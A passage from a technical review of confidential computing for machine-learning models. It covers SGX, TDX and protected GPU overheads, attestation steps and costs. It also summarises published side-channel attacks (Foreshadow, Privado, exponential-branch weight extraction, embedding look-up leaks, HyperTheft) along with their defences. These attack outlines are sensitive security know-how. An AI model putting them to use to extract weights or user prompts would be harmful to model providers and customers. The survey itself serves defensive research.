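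They used Intel's extension for PyTorch, the fastest of the frameworks they tried. They measured throughput by processing six inputs at once and keeping four candidate continuations for each, and latency with one input and one continuation. They ran each test directly on the machine ("bare metal"), in SGX under Gramine, in an ordinary virtual machine, and in a TDX virtual machine.

| Comparison on one socket | Overhead |
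|---|---|
| SGX against bare metal | 4.80–6.15% |
| TDX against bare metal | 5.51–10.68% |
| Ordinary virtual machine against bare metal | 1.82–5.38% |
| TDX against ordinary virtual machine | 3.02–7.01% |

Every configuration generated each token in well under 200 milliseconds, which is about how long people take to read a word. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights had overheads of 3.1 to 13.1%.

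SGX looks faster than TDX mainly because the TDX figures also include the overhead of virtualisation. Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine anyway, so for them TDX adds the 3 to 7% overhead in the last row. Dell Technologies also compared a virtual machine with and without TDX, and found less than 3% overhead for Llama 2 7B, measured as time per token for single requests with 32 to about 2,000 input tokens. Dell sells servers, and Intel provided the hardware for Chrapek and colleagues, so neither test is fully independent, but both groups name their baselines and their results roughly agree.

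Training also seems feasible in a protected virtual machine, at least for modest models. In a Google Cloud test without TDX, a recent Xeon machine trained a model 4.54 times as fast as an older machine. With TDX, it was 4.14 times as fast, so training took about 10% longer.

### Why the overhead fell

A language model generates one token at a time and reads nearly all its weights for each. Llama 2 7B in bfloat16 reads 14 GB per token, or about 3.4 million pages of 4 KB. The Vessels tests imply that an early SGX machine took 24 to 44 microseconds per page swap. If it had to swap in every page of Llama 2, paging alone would take roughly 80 to 150 seconds per token. With a large EPC, the weights stay in protected memory and this delay disappears.

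Recent Xeons also have Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), instructions that multiply small blocks of matrices. These are part of the processor, so code in an enclave can use them without an OCALL, a driver or any transfer of data to another device.

AMX made protected models much faster, but it was probably not the main reason for the low overhead. Chrapek and colleagues switched it off in a second server with two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580 processors. With bfloat16 and small batches, AMX improved performance by only 1 to 4%, yet TDX's overhead at those batch sizes was already only 7 to 10%. With large batches, AMX improved performance by several hundred per cent. It also reduced TDX's overhead by up to 30% for latency and 2% for throughput.

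Software support also affects latency. Without AMX, int8 latency was up to 1,700% higher than in a virtual machine with AMX, because Intel's library had no suitable int8 code for the older vector instructions. This increase is therefore not a measure of enclave overhead.

Most of the remaining overhead seems to come from memory encryption. When the researchers timed each part of the network, TDX added the most time to self-attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, and to one of the multiplications that follow it. Both move a lot of data.

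### Batches and long inputs

When requests are batched, the processor reads the weights once for the whole batch, so it does more arithmetic for each byte it decrypts. With int8, TDX's throughput overhead fell from 9–11% for small batches to 6% or less at a batch size of 64. With bfloat16, it fell from 7–10% to 4–7% at a batch size of around 512, with a low of 2% at 64.

Longer inputs initially reduced the overhead for the same reason, but it rose again beyond about 2,048 tokens. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and these eventually outgrow the processor's caches, so each new token requires more reads from encrypted memory.

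### The penalty for using two processors

Overheads were much higher when Chrapek and colleagues spread a model across both sockets, as they did with Llama 2 70B. TDX added 12.11 to 23.81%, and tokens took longer than 200 milliseconds. SGX added up to 230%.

Data moving between the sockets has to be encrypted and checked, which takes time. Memory placement was the larger problem. A processor reads its own memory faster than the other processor's, so software normally keeps data near the cores that use it. The TDX driver did not apply the researchers' placement instructions, and SGX presented all the memory as a single pool, so a program's data could all end up on one socket. Even on one socket, a setting that divides the processor's memory into smaller zones raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, so the researchers turned it off.

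TDX also used 2 MB memory pages despite a request for 1 GB pages, which meant more address lookups and accounted for 3 to 5 percentage points of the slowdown. Compared with a virtual machine with 2 MB pages, TDX was only 4 to 10% slower, even across two sockets. Better drivers could probably remove much of the two-socket slowdown, but the overhead of encryption between sockets would remain.

For a model that fits on one processor, SGX is slightly faster and needs less trusted code. TDX is easier to use and is the better choice for a model that needs two processors.

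### Protected CPU against GPU

In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) used one machine to measure the slowdowns from TDX protection and from running without a GPU. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on prompts of about 100 tokens, in batches of 15. The unprotected CPU was on average 13 times slower than the GPU, and the CPU with TDX was 14 times slower. TDX itself therefore slowed the CPU by a factor of only about 1.08.

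In 2019, Narra and colleagues had found that SGX slowed VGG-19 by a factor of 6.5, and that running on a CPU instead of a GPU slowed it by a further factor of about 16. The comparison is rough because the models and chips differ, but almost all of the improvement since then has been in the enclave overhead.

AMX has narrowed the speed gap between CPUs and GPUs. *DualPace* (2026) compares a 12-core Xeon with an Nvidia RTX 4090 on two of the large matrix multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B. The Xeon could be nearly 100 times slower with the older vector instructions, and about 10 times slower with AMX.

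The lower overhead also weakens the case for splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU. Batan Arachchige and colleagues built a split model that hides the inputs from the GPU much as Slalom does, but adds the noise to floating-point numbers without first rounding them to whole numbers. It was 8.4 times slower than the GPU alone, so its speedup over running everything in TDX was less than twofold, whereas Slalom's speedup on VGG-16 was more than tenfold.

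### When a CPU is cheaper

A slower machine can still be cheaper if its rent is low enough. Chrapek and colleagues compared a CPU machine using TDX with an Nvidia H100, a GPU with its own protection, on Llama 2 7B. They priced the CPU machine, with 128 GB of memory, at Google Cloud's spot rates, which apply to spare capacity.

With one request at a time, the GPU cost up to 100% more per token than the CPU, because the customer pays for the whole device even when it is mostly idle. The CPU's cost advantage shrank as batches grew and vanished at a batch size of 128. With long inputs, it vanished at smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of 4, doubling the input length turned an 86% advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

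Based on this result, CPUs are the better choice for small models with little traffic, such as a model behind an internal tool at a law firm. A busy service can combine requests into large batches, so it would usually do better with a protected GPU.

### Small distilled models and an example of cost

In *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2025) tested models small enough for chip designers to run on their own machines. Some were distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model. They ran the models with Ollama on a server with two Xeon Gold 6530 processors, the same type as in the single-socket Llama 2 tests.

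| Model | TDX, tokens per second | Unprotected CPU | Unprotected GPU | GPU relative to TDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 25.67 | 10.25 | 202.88 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.9 | 7.11 | 243.24 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.81 | 4.29 | 140.81 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.83 | 2.71 | 176.09 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 6.42 | 8.53 | 117.02 | 18.2 |

Dong and colleagues put the GPU's lead over TDX at about 9 times for the smaller models. In their figures, TDX is also two to five times faster than the unprotected CPU for those models, which they attribute to TDX's optimised use of the processor. Encryption cannot speed up arithmetic, so the unprotected runs were probably misconfigured. Another of their tests supports this, because a different 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model ran at a similar speed in TDX (7.49 tokens per second) but at only 1.99 on the unprotected CPU, less than a quarter of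 the speed in the table. The comparison between TDX and the GPU is more credible because it doesn't depend on the unprotected runs.

Quantising the 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights from 16 bits to about 4 cut its size from 3.6 GB to 1.1 GB and raised its speed in TDX from 8.89 to 25.67 tokens per second. The speed rose almost in proportion to the reduction in size, as expected when reading the weights takes most of the time.

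These speeds allow a rough estimate of cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second).

At 25.67 tokens per second, a million tokens take 10.8 hours. Chrapek and colleagues give a list price of $2,130 for the processor, so two cost $4,260. Spread over three years of continuous use, or 26,280 hours, that is 16 cents an hour, so a million tokens cost about $1.75, not counting memory, electricity or the rest of the server.

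The GPU produces a million tokens in 1.37 hours. On the same terms, its cost would equal that of TDX at a purchase price of about $33,700, 7.9 times the price of the two processors. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the TDX cost rises to about $7, and the GPU would be cheaper if it were bought for less than about $77,600. An H100 costs around $30,000, so GPUs compare much more favourably in this estimate than in the rental comparison.

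The two comparisons differ for several reasons. The GPU in this one was unprotected, and the TDX machine used 62 cores across two sockets, a setup in which TDX performs worst. Ollama is built on llama.cpp, which Chrapek and colleagues found considerably slower than Intel's extension, so better software could cut the cost of using TDX a good deal.

### Newer and larger models in 2026

In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) served a small public model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a private LoRA adapter. The user and the adapter's owner do not have to trust each other or the cloud operator. Each checks the TDX machine's attestation and confirms that the encrypted connection ends inside that machine. The user then sends a prompt, and the owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter. When the researchers altered the application or its boot settings, the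 checks failed and neither the prompt nor the key was sent.

The service took 0.94% longer than calling the model directly, and both gave identical output for all 400 test dialogues. Both versions ran inside the protected machine, so the difference covers only the network connection and other service software, not the overhead of TDX. The cloud machine reported that its security-critical components were out of date, which a strict policy would reject, so Li and colleagues relaxed the policy to continue. A customer would have to do the same or find another host.

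The older percentages may not carry over to newer processors, because encryption could take a larger share of the time if arithmetic speeds up more than memory does. *DualPace* cites measurements of 40 trillion operations per second with AMX on Intel's Granite Rapids chips, twice the figure for the 4th-generation Xeons. The *GCP C3 vs C4 benchmark* (2026) includes Granite Rapids machines with and without TDX, but it tests storage, encryption and general processor work, not language models.

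CPU servers can also hold far larger models than Llama 2. LMSYS (2025) described running DeepSeek R1 on a single Xeon 6 server without a GPU or a TEE. The model's 671 billion weights take about 671 GB at one byte each. An SGX version would need a two-socket machine with 1 TB of EPC, because one processor has only 512 GB. On two sockets, SGX added up to 230% overhead for Llama 2.

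## 2023 to 2026: GPUs with their own protection

Busy services and very large models still need GPUs, but an ordinary GPU leaves its memory and traffic open to the host. Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic with keys it shares only with the customer's virtual machine.

That machine must itself be a confidential virtual machine, under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. SGX enclaves do not qualify. A customer who uses a protected GPU therefore has to trust a whole guest operating system as well.

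### From power-on to the first prompt

Nvidia publishes only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in many of the details for the H100 by instrumenting Nvidia's open-source drivers and intercepting their exchanges with the GPU. (This is not the Gu whose team attacked Occlum's protection keys.) Setup runs as follows:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature.
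2. The GPU marks most of its memory as a protected region and raises a firewall, which stops the host from reading that region or most of the control registers.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
4. A verifier in the virtual machine asks for the GPU's certificates and a signed report. The signature traces back to a key that Nvidia burned into the chip, and an online service confirms that Nvidia has not revoked the certificates.
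5. The verifier compares the report's hashes of firmware and settings with Nvidia's reference values. If they match, the user can let the GPU accept work.

The virtual machine needs its own attestation, and a careful customer sends prompts or decryption keys only after both succeed. The two attestations took 1.16 seconds in Schambach and colleagues' test of EnclaveX. Their verifier ran on the same host and skipped some checks it did not support, so a real deployment would probably take longer, but attestation happens at start-up and not for each prompt.

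TDX and SEV-SNP don't let a device read the virtual machine's private memory. After setup, the driver therefore encrypts all data for the GPU and places it in a shared buffer in ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results return the same way. Each message carries an authentication tag that depends on a counter, so the GPU rejects altered or replayed messages.

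Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves some bookkeeping data readable, so the host can follow the commands' progress and might be able to repeat or reorder them. The team also read every control register from the host's side. The firewall returned zero for 99.78% of them, but 1,042 still gave other values, and outsiders don't know what most registers do. The team also could not fully examine CUDA, the closed-source software through which programs use the GPU.

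### What each generation protects

| Generation | GPU memory | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Behind a firewall, unencrypted | Encrypted, through the shared buffer | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Behind a firewall, encryption unconfirmed | Encrypted, through the shared buffer | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |

The entries for the links follow Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The sources differ on whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that it does, but Nvidia's white paper does not list this among the changes. Memory encryption matters only against an attacker who can probe the memory sealed inside the GPU's package, and doing so would quite likely destroy the chip.

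Hopper's links between GPUs are a bigger weakness, because Nvidia left them unencrypted for speed. When a model spans eight H100s, the GPUs exchange activations over these direct links, called NVLink, and anyone who can tap them can read the activations. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises protection across a whole rack at "near-unencrypted performance" for the generation after Blackwell, but the independent tests below don't cover that generation.

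The shared buffer should eventually disappear, because a standard called TDISP lets a virtual machine give a GPU access to its private memory over an encrypted connection. Blackwell is meant to support it, but according to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's release notes for driver 590 still list only the shared buffer for both generations. Linux gained initial support for encrypting the connection in February 2026.

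### Where one request spends its time

The extra copy causes little of the slowdown for a language model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 9 billion weights on one B200, using the serving program vLLM. With eight requests in progress, producing the next token for each took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it.

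Suppose one of those requests has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200. At 4 bytes per token, the prompt is 4 KB, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds to send at the encrypted rate measured for transfers of that size. Reading back each new token takes about 0.005 milliseconds. Leaving out the time to process the prompt, the request divides up like this:

| | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
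| Copying the prompt and the tokens | Under 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Computing, with ordinary overheads | 902 ms | 902 ms |
| Added delay from commands and waiting | None | 455 ms |
| Total | 902 ms | 1,358 ms |

Most of the slowdown in the third row comes from the commands the processor sends to the GPU to start each piece of work. In confidential mode, each command takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted control channel. vLLM sends about 185 commands per token, which adds 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured 2.28. Elsewhere in the paper, Asad and Grunseid link the same slowdown to the GPU being idle while each token is sent back, so it is uncertain how much comes from commands and how much from waiting. Encryption itself used only 0.5% of processor time, so it is a minor factor.

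This is why the percentage overhead is highest for small batches and short inputs. The added 2.28 milliseconds stay roughly the same regardless of how much work each command starts. If a larger batch stretched the unprotected step to 15 milliseconds, the overhead would drop from 50% to 15%. A longer prompt also lowers the percentage, because it gives the GPU more arithmetic per command.

Protection slows bulk transfers badly, but a server that keeps its model in GPU memory makes them only when it loads the weights. Asad and Grunseid report 51.6 GB per second without protection, and either 3.5 or about 10 with it, depending on the test. At those rates, the 140 GB of Llama 2 70B would take about 3 seconds to load unprotected and 14 to 40 seconds protected. If a model doesn't fit in GPU memory and the server has to bring in weights for every token, secure paging becomes a problem again, this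 time in transfers to the GPU.

### One GPU: from under 1% to 74%

Schambach and colleagues tested EnclaveX with Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, inside a TDX virtual machine. The baseline was an ordinary virtual machine with the GPU's protection off. For the first two rows, they used 128-token inputs and outputs and raised the batch size from 1 to 64. For the third, they kept the batch size at 1 and lengthened the input from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

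| Measure | Overhead at the light end | Overhead at the heavy end |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 62.8% | 35.0% |
| Time between tokens | 73.9% | 35.2% |
| Time to first token | 38.3% | 11.2% |

The throughput percentages must be relative to the protected machine's speed, which makes the actual loss about 26% to 39%. If protection had cut throughput by 62.8%, each token would have taken about 2.7 times as long, but the time between tokens rose by at most 73.9%. Even the largest loss is far smaller than the 14-fold gap between a TDX-protected CPU and a GPU.

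EnclaveX's SCONE layer added no measurable delay to the protected virtual machine because it runs in simulation mode, which leaves memory protection to TDX and passes system calls straight to the guest's kernel. SCONE still attests the application, which took 15 milliseconds on average. This check adds little delay, but the result is not evidence that a full library operating system would add as little.

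Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested a single H100 rented from Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report throughput drops of 17.7% for Mistral 7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B, again as percentages of the protected speed. Relative to the unprotected speed, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%. The first token took 22 to 28% longer. Their results under heavy load are more useful to an operator. With 32 requests in progress, the protected Qwen3 server had reached its limit while the unprotected one still had spare capacity, and the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the protected server and 2.9 seconds on the unprotected one.

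Much of this overhead comes from software. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34 to 39% for an 8-billion-weight model on the standard version of SGLang, another serving program. SGLang normally copies each token back while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode other work had to wait for the copy. After they moved the copy to a separate thread, the loss with a 72-billion-weight model was typically around 1% or less, and 6.5% at worst. Comparing those two results exaggerates the gain, because a fixed delay slows a larger model proportionally less. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the change cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. EnclaveX's tests used serving software from January 2025, so newer software might well lower its overhead figures too.

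### Eight GPUs

The best multi-GPU measurements also come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai. They are independent of Nvidia but probably care about the result. They served MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights but uses only 6 billion of them for each token, with protection on and off on the same machine. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, outputs of 2,048 and 32 requests at once, eight B200s lost 2.8% of their throughput in one session and 3.6% in another when protection was on. Four B200s lost 1.5%, and delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

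Answer length made the biggest difference. With outputs of only 256 tokens, eight GPUs lost 14.4%. To process a prompt, the GPUs must exchange a lot of data over encrypted NVLink and wait for it. They exchange far less for each token of the answer, so a long answer spreads the initial delay over more tokens. According to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the encryption runs at close to full speed. In the B200 tests, direct copies between GPUs lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth. For operations that combine data from all the GPUs, the paper reports a loss of about 10%, but its figures show 13 and 16%.

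Nvidia advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. In its test of a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on eight B300 GPUs, protection reduces throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, with an average loss of about 4%. Only two of the 14 configurations reach 98%.

GPUs exchange data throughout training, so there is less opportunity to hide the delay. Asad and Grunseid found that protection made a training step on eight B200s take 11 to 13% longer with 2-byte numbers or a tuned mixture of experts, and 24% longer with 1-byte numbers on a dense model.

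### A whole guest system to trust

According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud were the only clouds renting out protected H100s in production in 2025, and no cloud yet offered the newer B100 with protection. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, which package applications for the cloud, describe running each container in a confidential virtual machine and list single H100s, H200s and B200s, as well as multi-GPU systems.

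The case for this arrangement is mainly practical, because a GPU driver needs a full kernel and an enclave lacks one. The driver and CUDA run unchanged inside a confidential virtual machine. Customers who need GPU speed have no comparable option with less trusted code.

The first objection to relying on these GPUs is the amount of code that must be trusted. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.4 million lines in Nvidia's kernel driver, of which fewer than 10,000 serve confidential computing. The driver alone is slightly larger than Graphene-SGX and its C library combined, and Linux and CUDA add more. The defence Haven's designers gave, that customers could inspect the code, is weaker here because CUDA and the GPU's firmware are closed source.

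Many clouds manage their applications with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command shell inside a confidential virtual machine. EnclaveX therefore releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and disables memory dumping in the guest. This restores some of SGX's separation between a program and its operating system, though the guest's kernel must still be trusted.

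The trade seems good for a machine that runs one model and lets no administrators log in. It is harder to defend for a general-purpose server that runs many services and has several people who know the root password.

### ASGARD: a protected accelerator on a small chip

None of these GPU protections are available on phones, where TrustZone's small secure part typically has no access to an accelerator. Even Nvidia's small DGX Spark computer lacks confidential computing, according to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, another thread on the company's forum.

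*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the model in a protected virtual machine. It uses a Rockchip processor with a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural networks, and builds on protected KVM, a small trusted hypervisor for Arm chips. To start inference, the hypervisor gives the virtual machine control of the NPU and restricts the NPU to the virtual machine's memory. Afterwards it resets the NPU and returns it to the ordinary system. Each handover takes at most a few hundredths of a millisecond.

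The remaining delay came from interrupts. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it interrupts the processor. The untrusted host handles interrupts, so the virtual machine has to stop and restart. ASGARD plans the network's execution so that unsupported operations run together where possible. For the decoder of a small language model, this cut the number of exits from the virtual machine from 38 to 20 and the overhead from 33.9% to 3.3%. Across six models, latency ranged from 1.4% lower than without protection to 6.1% higher. It could be lower with protection because the unprotected baseline did not use the improved plan.

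Moon and colleagues also kept the trusted code small. They added about 2,200 lines to a 12,000-line hypervisor and cut the guest's software from 28 MB to 17.4 MB, partly by switching off 471 of the kernel's 915 options. A cloud provider could trim a GPU's guest system in the same way, although the guest would still need the large GPU driver.

ASGARD does not encrypt memory, so it does not protect against someone who attaches a probe to the board. It also trusts the software in TrustZone's secure part. If the attacker is the customer, as in MLCapsule's threat model, ASGARD therefore stops only attacks made through software. The test models were also small, and the language model processed 16 tokens at a time.

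### Gaps across 51 designs

Wang and colleagues' survey covers 51 TEE designs for accelerators, published between 2018 and 2025, and finds the H100's protection unusually complete. Of the 44 accelerators used in these designs, 34 had no attestation, so a customer could not tell a genuine device from an imitation. Only Nvidia, Huawei and Graphcore had built a complete attestation system for their chips. Thirty of the 51 designs are open to physical attack because they do not encrypt memory. The survey rates this danger as minimal for memory stacked inside the accelerator's package, as on the H100, but not for memory chips on a circuit board.

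Most of the designs are also hard to port. Forty-three support a single type of accelerator, and only 12 teams released their source code.

TDISP can remove the shared buffer, but it does not shrink the driver. Data may also need re-encrypting as it moves between processor and accelerator, because processors encrypt memory in blocks of 64 bytes, while accelerators work more efficiently with blocks of kilobytes or megabytes. Wang and colleagues simulated a neural processor that coordinates two such schemes through a shared buffer. For language models of 1 to 9 billion weights, the coordination added 48 to 73% to the time before the first token and 40 to 45% to the time for the rest of the answer. Removing the buffer would save part of that time, but an accelerator that encrypts its own memory in larger blocks would still have to convert the data.

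## 2018 to 2026: attacks on enclaves and the cost of defences

Running a whole model inside an enclave is worth the overhead only if the weights and inputs stay secret. Since 2018, researchers have extracted both from working enclaves. Some attacks need only software on the host, while others require opening the server. Defences against the software attacks often add little overhead, but current processors have no complete defence against the physical ones.

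### Foreshadow and Intel's response

Foreshadow, an attack that two research teams published in August 2018, let software outside an enclave read the enclave's secrets. To save time, Intel's chips could briefly compute with enclave data held in a core's innermost cache before they had finished checking whether the program was allowed to see it. They discarded the result, but the computation left traces that an attacker could measure. The attacker had to run code on the same machine, but didn't need physical access or a bug in the enclave's program.

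The researchers also extracted the attestation key of Intel's quoting enclave. An attacker with that key can sign a false report that genuine code is running in a genuine enclave. MLCapsule's secrecy proof holds only if nobody can forge such a report. A customer with the key could pose as an enclave, and the provider would send the weights to an unprotected program. Hanzlik and colleagues therefore advised against using the SGX processors of the time.

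Intel responded to Foreshadow with microcode, the low-level software inside a processor, that clears the cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. Two threads on one core share that cache, so Intel also made attestation show whether a machine runs two threads per core. It renewed the attestation keys so that providers could reject machines without the update, and it fixed the flaw in the hardware of later processors. Foreshadow is no longer a reason to avoid SGX. Leakage through memory accesses has lasted longer because SGX was never designed to prevent it.

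### How a branch reveals an input

The operating system cannot read an enclave's pages, but it manages them and can observe which ones the enclave uses. If the pages used depend on secret data, the pattern of use reveals something about that data. Most of a neural network's computation does not leak data this way, because matrix multiplication, which *Privado* puts at over 90% of the computation, reads the same weights in the same order for every input.

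The risk of leaking data is in the steps between multiplications. For example, a program can compute ReLU by writing a zero only when it finds a negative value. It then writes to memory for −3 but not for 2, so someone observing the writes can tell which values were negative.

Privado, from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, tested whether this was enough to reveal the label a network gives an encrypted image, which could be a diagnosis if the image is a medical scan. The attacker runs the server and also signs up as a customer. The attacker submits 10,000 images, records which way the ReLU branches go in the last layers, and trains a simple classifier to predict the network's label from that record. The classifier then predicted the labels of other images with 97% accuracy for handwritten digits and 71% for CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks were 99% and 79% accurate, so the attacker learned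 nearly as much as the customer who sent the image.

This was a worst case, because the attacker saw every memory address. The networks were also small and had only ten possible labels.

### Privado's fix and its 1% overhead

The researchers found that every input-dependent branch in the Torch framework either assigned a value or did nothing. This was true of 15 of Torch's 18 activation functions, max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small region), and the final choice of the highest-scoring class.

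Privado rewrites these branches automatically. A compiler tool marks the inputs and weights as sensitive, traces them through Torch's source code and finds the branches that depend on them. The new code loads both possible values into processor registers, which the operating system cannot observe. A conditional-move instruction selects one, and the program always writes the result to memory. The program therefore makes the same memory accesses for −3 as for 2, and its accuracy doesn't change.

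The table gives the time per image on one core of a desktop processor with about 90 MB of usable EPC.

| Network | Unprotected | In SGX | In SGX, branches removed | Total overhead | Page faults per second of unprotected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.0 ms | 0.70 ms | 0.73 ms | −27.4% | 0 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.49 s | 0.38 s | 0.387 s | −21.0% | 0 |
| Four-layer network for digits | 0.70 ms | 0.569 ms | 0.571 ms | −18.7% | 0 |
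| ResNet-110 | 0.38 s | 0.32 s | 0.324 s | −14.6% | 0 |
| VGG-19 | 0.62 s | 0.61 s | 0.611 s | −1.4% | 0 |
| WideResNet | 12.3 s | 14.2 s | 14.23 s | 15.6% | 5,080 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 9.14 s | 10.9 s | 10.91 s | 19.3% | 7,302 |
| Inception-v3 | 6.56 s | 8.64 s | 8.65 s | 31.7% | 14,935 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.51 s | 6.19 s | 6.21 s | 37.6% | 18,412 |
| DenseNet | 3.08 s | 5.60 s | 5.64 s | 83.1% | 44,439 |
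| AlexNet | 0.99 s | 1.88 s | 1.885 s | 90.4% | 65,245 |

(The paper prints −26.6% for SqueezeNet, but its own times give −21.0%.)

Removing the branches added about 1% on average and less than 4% for any network. Page faults caused most of the remaining overhead. Among the six networks too large for the EPC, a higher rate of page faults always came with a higher overhead. Dividing the added time by the number of faults gives 14 to 31 microseconds per fault, similar to the 24 to 44 microseconds per page swap in the Vessels tests.

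The overheads are negative because Intel's SGX library allocated memory faster than the standard library in the baseline, and the five small networks had no paging to offset the gain. These negative values also lower the average overhead, which the paper gives as 17.18%. For the six larger networks alone, it was about 46%. Newer servers with a large EPC avoid the paging, and the fix should still add little overhead on them.

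### Weights from the exponential function

Privado treats the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh as safe because their formulas contain no conditions. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) showed in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* that the code that computes them may still branch. Both use the exponential function, which many mathematical libraries, including Intel's own for SGX, compute in separate branches for very large, very small and ordinary values.

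Spielman and colleagues assume an attacker who has administrator rights on the host and can interrupt the enclave after each instruction. The branch the code takes reveals roughly how large a neuron's weighted sum was, and the attacker can vary the inputs to work out the weights. The test network had 11 inputs, and its first layer had 1,200 weights and biases. After some calibration, they recovered these with about 20 queries each, or 24,000 in total. The average error was below 1%, although the worst estimate was badly wrong. They only partly recovered the deeper layers.

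The attack needs fewer queries than the 100 or so per parameter they cite for ordinary model stealing, but it scales badly. At 20 queries per weight, a 4096 × 4096 layer would take over 300 million queries. A small, valuable model, such as one for trading shares, is a more realistic target, and a query limit like MLCapsule's would help protect it.

Spielman and colleagues also found that ReLU did not leak in PyTorch, TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite, so Privado's original attack would probably fail against many current builds. In the small version of TensorFlow they attacked, however, ReLU leaked when they turned compiler optimisation off. PyTorch's sigmoid leaked, and its softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, was safe only if the processor offered certain vector instructions. An SGX program usually has to get this information from the untrusted host, which could falsely report that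 the instructions are missing and so make the program use the leaky version.

A leak from a model running on a rented server can reveal both the customer's inputs and the provider's weights to the server's operator. If the model runs on the customer's own machine, the attacker already knows the inputs, so a leak harms only the provider, by revealing the weights.

Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, recovered architectures instead of weights by timing each instruction in an SGX enclave. They identified the layers and their settings with 97.3% accuracy for Darknet, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime. The attacker must control the host and know which version of the library the enclave runs, but does not need physical access. The attack harms providers who rely on keeping the architecture secret, but not MLCapsule or Privado, which both treat it as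 public.

### Every token selects a row

Privado's method rewrites branches, so it cannot remove a leak in language models that comes from the memory addresses they read. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by reading one row of a large table. The token's number determines the row, so anyone who sees which row the enclave reads knows the token. Generated tokens go through the same table, which exposes the answer as well as the prompt.

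Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, demonstrated the leak on a recommendation model in SGX and compared three defences:

- A linear scan reads the whole table for every look-up. With 50,000 rows of 768 four-byte numbers, that is about 154 MB per token.
- Oblivious RAM (ORAM) shuffles and re-encrypts the data at each access, so that the pattern of reads reveals practically nothing. It made look-ups about 200 times slower for a prompt of 256 tokens.
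- Deep hash embedding drops the table. It hashes the token's number and computes the embedding with a few fully connected layers, which read the same weights for every token.

The third option is slower than an ordinary look-up, but look-ups take up little of a language model's running time. On GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it added only 2 to 5% to the running time of an unprotected version. It was up to 1.32 times faster than ORAM at processing prompts and up to 1.07 times faster at generating tokens. The provider has to fine-tune the model after replacing the table, and Umar and colleagues report comparable output quality.

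For recommendation models, which have many tables of very different sizes, combining linear scans and hash embeddings worked best. It ran up to 3.08 times faster than ORAM without losing accuracy.

The 5% overhead for Llama 2 in SGX presumably excludes any such protection, since Chrapek and colleagues used standard software. If the GPT-2 result also holds for Llama 2, the total overhead with protection added would still be around 10%.

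### Patterns in encrypted memory

Newer SGX processors lack replay protection, which was dropped to allow a larger EPC. Their memory encryption is also deterministic, so the same 16 bytes at the same address always produce the same ciphertext under a given key. AMD's SEV has this weakness too. Someone who watches the ciphertext over time can tell when a value repeats and can build a dictionary of values that are easy to guess.

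On AMD machines, the host's software could once read the ciphertext. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this to copy what a network does without recovering its exact weights. The attack recorded when successive writes to an address produced identical ciphertext, and a second network was trained to turn these records into working substitute weights. More than 8,000 sets of substitute weights reached 77 to 97% accuracy. The attacker sent the victim no queries and only had to know the type of input and task. For a model with several classes, the attacker had to observe one run per class.

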